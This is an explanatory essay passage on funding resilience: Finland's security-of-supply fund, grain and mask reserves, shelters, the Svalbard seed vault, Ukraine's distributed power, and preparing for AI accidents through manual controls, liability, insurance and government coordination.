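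Making the company liable for its customers' losses would not change this decision, because a failure would already bankrupt the company and leave it nothing to pay them with. Manheim's argument depends on the fact that a firm's losses stop at bankruptcy, however much damage its failure does to others. Liability works better if the law also requires insurance. An insurer would charge at least $5 million a year to cover the customers' losses, and the company could avoid most of that charge by spending $3 million on the backup.

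The customers could also pay. Any sum between $2 million and $5 million would leave both sides better off, and a single large customer might well offer it. But if 500 small towns each stood to gain $10,000, each would be tempted to let the others pay. A government can get around this with a subsidy, as several have done for chip plants.

If this argument is right, companies will buy some backups, but too few. If the same backup saved the company $4 million a year, the company would buy it without help.

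Politicians are also tempted to cut reserves, and each annual budget gives them a chance to do it. If a reserve guards against a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it will be needed is about 8% over a four-year term and about 64% over fifty years. A finance minister who cuts the reserve will probably leave office before the cut does any harm, and can spend the savings on something voters notice. Keeping the reserve earns little credit, because few people notice when it prevents a shortage.

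### How Finland pays

Finland has 5.6 million people, shares a long border with Russia and depends heavily on shipping through the Baltic Sea. It pays for spare capability with a small fee on energy use, which goes into a fund outside the national budget. A minister would have to change the law to spend that money elsewhere.

The current law took effect on 1 April 2026. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026), each ministry is responsible for supplies in its own field, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates them. The agency runs the fund, manages stocks and helps companies and public bodies prepare.

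A protected fund can still run down. The fee's revenue came mainly from fossil fuels, and the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the yearly amount had almost halved since the early 2000s, after inflation. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* shows that the fee raised €36.4 million in 2025, less than the €40.0 million cost of stockpiling. The agency had run persistent deficits even though it gave up some measures it considered important.

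The new law raises the fee and collects most of it from electricity. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* estimates revenue of about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, or roughly €16 per resident. But the law also moves the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, into the national budget, where politicians can cut them more easily.

The agency puts the yearly cost of stockpiling at €4.53 per resident. That figure leaves out capital costs, and most of the fund's roughly €2 billion is in stockpiled goods. At 3% interest, every €1 billion held this way costs another €30 million a year, or about €5 per resident.

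Companies also bear some of the costs. They plan and hold exercises together in 27 "pools", each covering a field such as electricity, ports or food retailing. The auditors could not establish how much extra the companies spend, but concluded that the fund could never cover it. Finland's system therefore depends on businesses continuing to think the work is worthwhile.

Voluntary cooperation has limits. The agency interviewed 140 critical companies about cybersecurity in 2025 and found their capabilities no better than in 2022, though the threats had grown. Some public bodies had also failed to budget for critical functions, so the agency paid for them from the fund, including the salaries of officials at the national cybersecurity centre. If a fund is protected from cuts, other public bodies may start expecting it to cover their costs.

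### Grain, masks and shelters

Finland's reserves would cover nine months of grain use and five months of oil and gas use, according to Hivert (2026), *Finland’s strategic reserves model sets an example for Europe in crisis preparedness*. The grain figure may change, because the authorities had earlier planned to reduce it, according to Népszava's *Finnország minden válságra tartalékokat halmoz fel, az Európai Unió is tanulna tőle*. Farmers, cooperatives and companies hold much of the stock. They also store seed, fertiliser and pesticides, so that farmers can sow the next crop if imports stop.

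*Finland is ready for the next crisis* (Ilomäki 2025) reports that Finland produces about 80% of its own food. If it could keep producing 80% of the grain it needs, a nine-month stock would last 45 months, by the formula used earlier for refuges. Farming needs machinery and fuel, so the agency stores fuel for farms and food lorries. Packaging is a weaker point, because mills need it to supply flour and Finnish factories cannot make enough of every kind.

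Storing grain is fairly easy because people eat it every day, so workers can release the oldest grain first and replace it with new grain. With perfect rotation, each item stays in store for the size of the stock divided by normal consumption. Grain in a nine-month stock is therefore never much more than nine months old, while a stock of masks equal to ten years of ordinary use would contain masks nearly ten years old.

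The Covid pandemic exposed this difference. The National Audit Office of Finland judged that the country had mainly succeeded in safeguarding supplies, and that the worst problems were with protective equipment for healthcare early in the pandemic. The Nomad Today reported that some of the equipment hospitals received from the reserve had passed its use date. Demand then far exceeded supply, and the audit office's *Security of supply and safeguards during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes urgent direct purchases by the agency and hospital districts. The agency's chief executive, Tomi Lounema, resigned in April 2020 after admitting that it had spent millions of euros on equipment unsuitable for hospitals, according to The Nomad Today's *Security Supply Center CEO resigns after face mask fiasco*.

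Without the reserve, hospitals would have had even less equipment in the first weeks. The pandemic hardly tested the grain stores. Many countries without nine months of grain also avoided serious food shortages in 2020, so it is much harder to credit the reserves with keeping food in the shops.

Finland funds its shelters differently, through a 1958 law that made developers build them into new buildings. The rule now covers homes, offices and factories of more than 1,200 square metres, according to the defence news site Defence24. The cost becomes part of the building's price, so no later government can recover it by cutting a budget. Finland now has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, or 87% of the population. Owners must maintain them, and many use them as sports centres or swimming pools in peacetime. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that a small number have faults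 that would stop them being usable within the 72 hours the law allows.

A central agency helped because no single company could see what the others lacked, but centralisation also created a weakness. The auditors found that the chief executive had controlled almost all of the agency's internal guidelines since 2020, including those on risk management, and that nobody had a complete picture of the fund's risks. The 2026 law adds a steering group drawn from all the ministries.

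oiip's *Preparing for a rainy day* suggests that the European Union could set up a similar agency. Ilomäki, who works for the Finnish one, is more cautious and notes that the country's strong institutions, habit of cooperation and high food production may not exist elsewhere. The lesson that travels best is probably the funding: a small fee with a legal purpose, from a source that will not shrink.

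### Seeds from Aleppo

Seed collections are a cheaper form of reserve, and war has tested one of them. Gene banks store thousands of varieties of wheat, barley and other crops, which breeders use to find traits such as resistance to a new disease. Breeders used older kinds of corn this way after the 1970 blight.

Norway paid to build the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain. Gene banks around the world send duplicates of their seeds there. Storage is free. Each gene bank still owns its boxes, and nobody else may withdraw them. A country can therefore protect its collection without giving a rival access to it.

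The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its main gene bank near Aleppo in Syria. It had sent duplicates of most of its collection to the Svalbard seed vault before the civil war cut its researchers off from the originals. In 2015 it made the first withdrawal from the vault, of about 38,000 samples, and it withdrew more in 2017 and 2019. Its staff planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and used the harvest to rebuild the working collection and send new duplicates back to Svalbard.

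Replanting replaced what ICARDA had lost and restored the backup. If a gene bank has a 1% chance of losing its collection each year, the chance of loss over fifty years is about 39%. With a second, independent copy at the same annual risk, the chance of losing both is about 16% if nobody ever replaces a lost copy, and about 5% if staff can replace one within five years.

Without Svalbard, ICARDA would not have lost everything, because other gene banks held some duplicates and the Aleppo collection survived at least the early fighting. But rebuilding would have taken longer and might have left gaps. The gene banks needed only a little coordination, in the form of a common store and rules they could trust, and each kept running its own collection.

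The vault's boxes would have been of little use if ICARDA had not still had scientists, land and money in other countries to plant the seeds. The vault also cannot protect crops that do not grow from storable seed, such as bananas. In 2016 meltwater ran into its entrance tunnel, though it did not reach the seeds.

### Electricity under attack

Ukraine has had to build much of its spare capability during the war. Russia has attacked Ukrainian power stations and substations since 2022, and hospitals, waterworks and blocks of flats have used diesel generators, small gas-fired plants and solar panels with batteries to keep running during blackouts.

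Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency reports in *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland’s Security of Supply* (2026) that the destruction of a small unit causes less disruption than the loss of a large, centralised one.

Air defence complicates this. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and one hit disables any plant.

| How the capacity is arranged | Average loss | Chance of losing everything |
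|---|---|---|
| Fifty undefended plants of 20 megawatts each | 200 megawatts | None |
| One plant whose defences stop 90% of missiles | About 650 megawatts | About 65% |
| One plant whose defences stop 99% of missiles | About 96 megawatts | About 10% |

A very well-defended large plant loses less on average, but it can still lose everything. Few countries can stop 99% of missiles, and the same defences cannot protect fifty sites at once.

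Small plants have not replaced Ukraine's large ones. Three nuclear power stations have supplied more than half of the country's electricity for most of the war, and their power reaches cities through large substations that are also targets. Many small generators share a dependence on gas or diesel, and Russia has attacked gas production too. Ukraine has relied on imports from its European neighbours and on crews who repeatedly repair the grid.

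Without their own generators, many hospitals and pumping stations would have stopped whenever the grid failed. The generators' effect on the country's total supply is harder to isolate, because imports, repairs and planned blackouts also helped to balance the grid. Scattered generation has been a good way to keep the most important services running, because a hospital can start its generator without asking anyone. But it has been a poor substitute for the national grid, which needs an operator to match supply to demand every second.

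The Finnish agency stresses that stocks and backup systems are not enough in a war that lasts for years. Staff must also be available, repairs must be quick, and ordinary businesses must keep operating. Much of Ukraine's equipment came from foreign governments, which paid for it after the damage was obvious. If a shock destroyed capabilities everywhere at once, no foreign governments would be able to help in this way.

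### Preparing for AI failures

Plans for AI include close equivalents of household kits and backup generators. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects a future of "normal AI accidents". The phrase adapts Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly linked systems will have accidents that no designer foresaw. If AI agents act quickly inside such systems, prevention will sometimes fail, so Jackson wants people at every level to be ready.

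| Who would act | Examples of what they would do | Who else would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Keep some money where an AI agent cannot reach it, check important advice, store a few days' supplies | Emergency services, which would have fewer people to help |
| Firms | Limit what agents may do and how fast, plan for AI failures | Customers, suppliers and anyone on the same network |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep manual controls, learn to isolate one faulty AI system without closing a whole data centre | Almost everyone in the area |
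| State and local governments | Keep backup communications, rehearse AI incidents, settle who may disconnect a dangerous system | Residents and neighbouring areas |
| National governments | Set liability and insurance rules, share warnings, prepare for pandemics, help workers whom AI displaces | The whole country, and sometimes others |

Benefits to outsiders grow towards the bottom of the table, so private motives fall furthest short there. A household that protects its savings gets most of the benefit itself. An electricity company that keeps manual controls pays to train staff and maintain old equipment, but its customers get most of the benefit.

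Jackson also describes a weakest-link problem, in which firms hesitate to protect themselves because a careless neighbour could still pass on the damage. Suppose ten connected firms each have a 5% yearly chance of starting an incident that costs every firm $100 million. Protection costs a firm $3 million a year and reduces its own chance of starting an incident to 1%.

If no other firm protects itself, the first to do so cuts its expected loss by only $2.5 million, which is less than the protection costs. Once the other nine are protected, the tenth cuts its expected loss by about $3.7 million, which makes protection worth buying. All ten would be far better off protected, since the yearly chance of an incident would fall from 40% to under 10%, but no firm wants to go first. A binding agreement would be enough to solve this, without a subsidy. Jackson suggests that businesses could cooperate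 or governments could lead.

He hopes that self-interest will help motivate countries to prepare for accidents, because those that handle accidents well could overtake those that develop advanced AI first. In his illustration, a runner-up with 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the leader. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 90, the leader gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. A runner-up that started three years late would match the leader's total gains about ten years after the leader started.

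The result depends heavily on costs being almost as large as benefits. If accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the same 5% saving would take more than 500 years to make up for a three-year delay. The illustration also leaves out what the resilience costs. Competition is therefore a strong reason to prepare when accidents are frequent and expensive. But preparation would have to begin while accidents still cost little, when competition is only a weak reason for it.

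Insurance could make companies pay now for the risk of a future disaster, as in the chemical company example. But insurers need some idea of how often accidents happen and how bad they can be. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared insurers would stop covering terrorism, and he expects similar difficulties with AI. Governments may have to cover the largest losses, in which case taxpayers would end up paying.

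### When the government is the weak link

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires action and investment from many more people than restricting AI does. A government may only need to give orders to a few companies to restrict a model, but to build resilience it has to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies, set up early warning systems and get information quickly to schools, hospitals and small firms.

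They attribute the American federal government's slowness to decades of added procedures and new ways to block decisions. When they wrote, the government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spread capabilities because they distrust central power. Many groups can hold the capabilities, but someone still has to find out which suppliers they share, pay for what none of them will buy and make sure that the weakest are not left out. Finland manages this, but it is a small country with long experience and a high level of trust. Even there, auditors found goals without matching budgets, and Demos Helsinki's *Towards more systemic crisis governance* (2026), a government-financed study of the pandemic, called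 for a more comprehensive approach with more room to adapt.

The difficulty is a reason to prefer measures that need little continuing attention, such as building rules and earmarked fees, over programmes that must be justified again every year. It does not make restriction the safer choice, because a government that cannot organise flood drills may also struggle to keep powerful models secret for long, and would be less prepared when they spread.

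Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. By Manheim's reasoning, this is also a drawback, because companies that do not pay for the risks they create have less reason to reduce them. A fee on commercial AI services, modelled on Finland's fee on electricity, could help pay for manual controls and security staff at small hospitals and waterworks. The fee would have to be small, because it would raise the price of useful services as well as risky ones.

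Some preparation can start without any of this. A family can keep a second bank account, and a firm can limit what its AI agents may order in an hour. But only a government can give a local emergency manager the legal power to disconnect a data centre, and Jackson warns that this power should be settled before the manager needs it.
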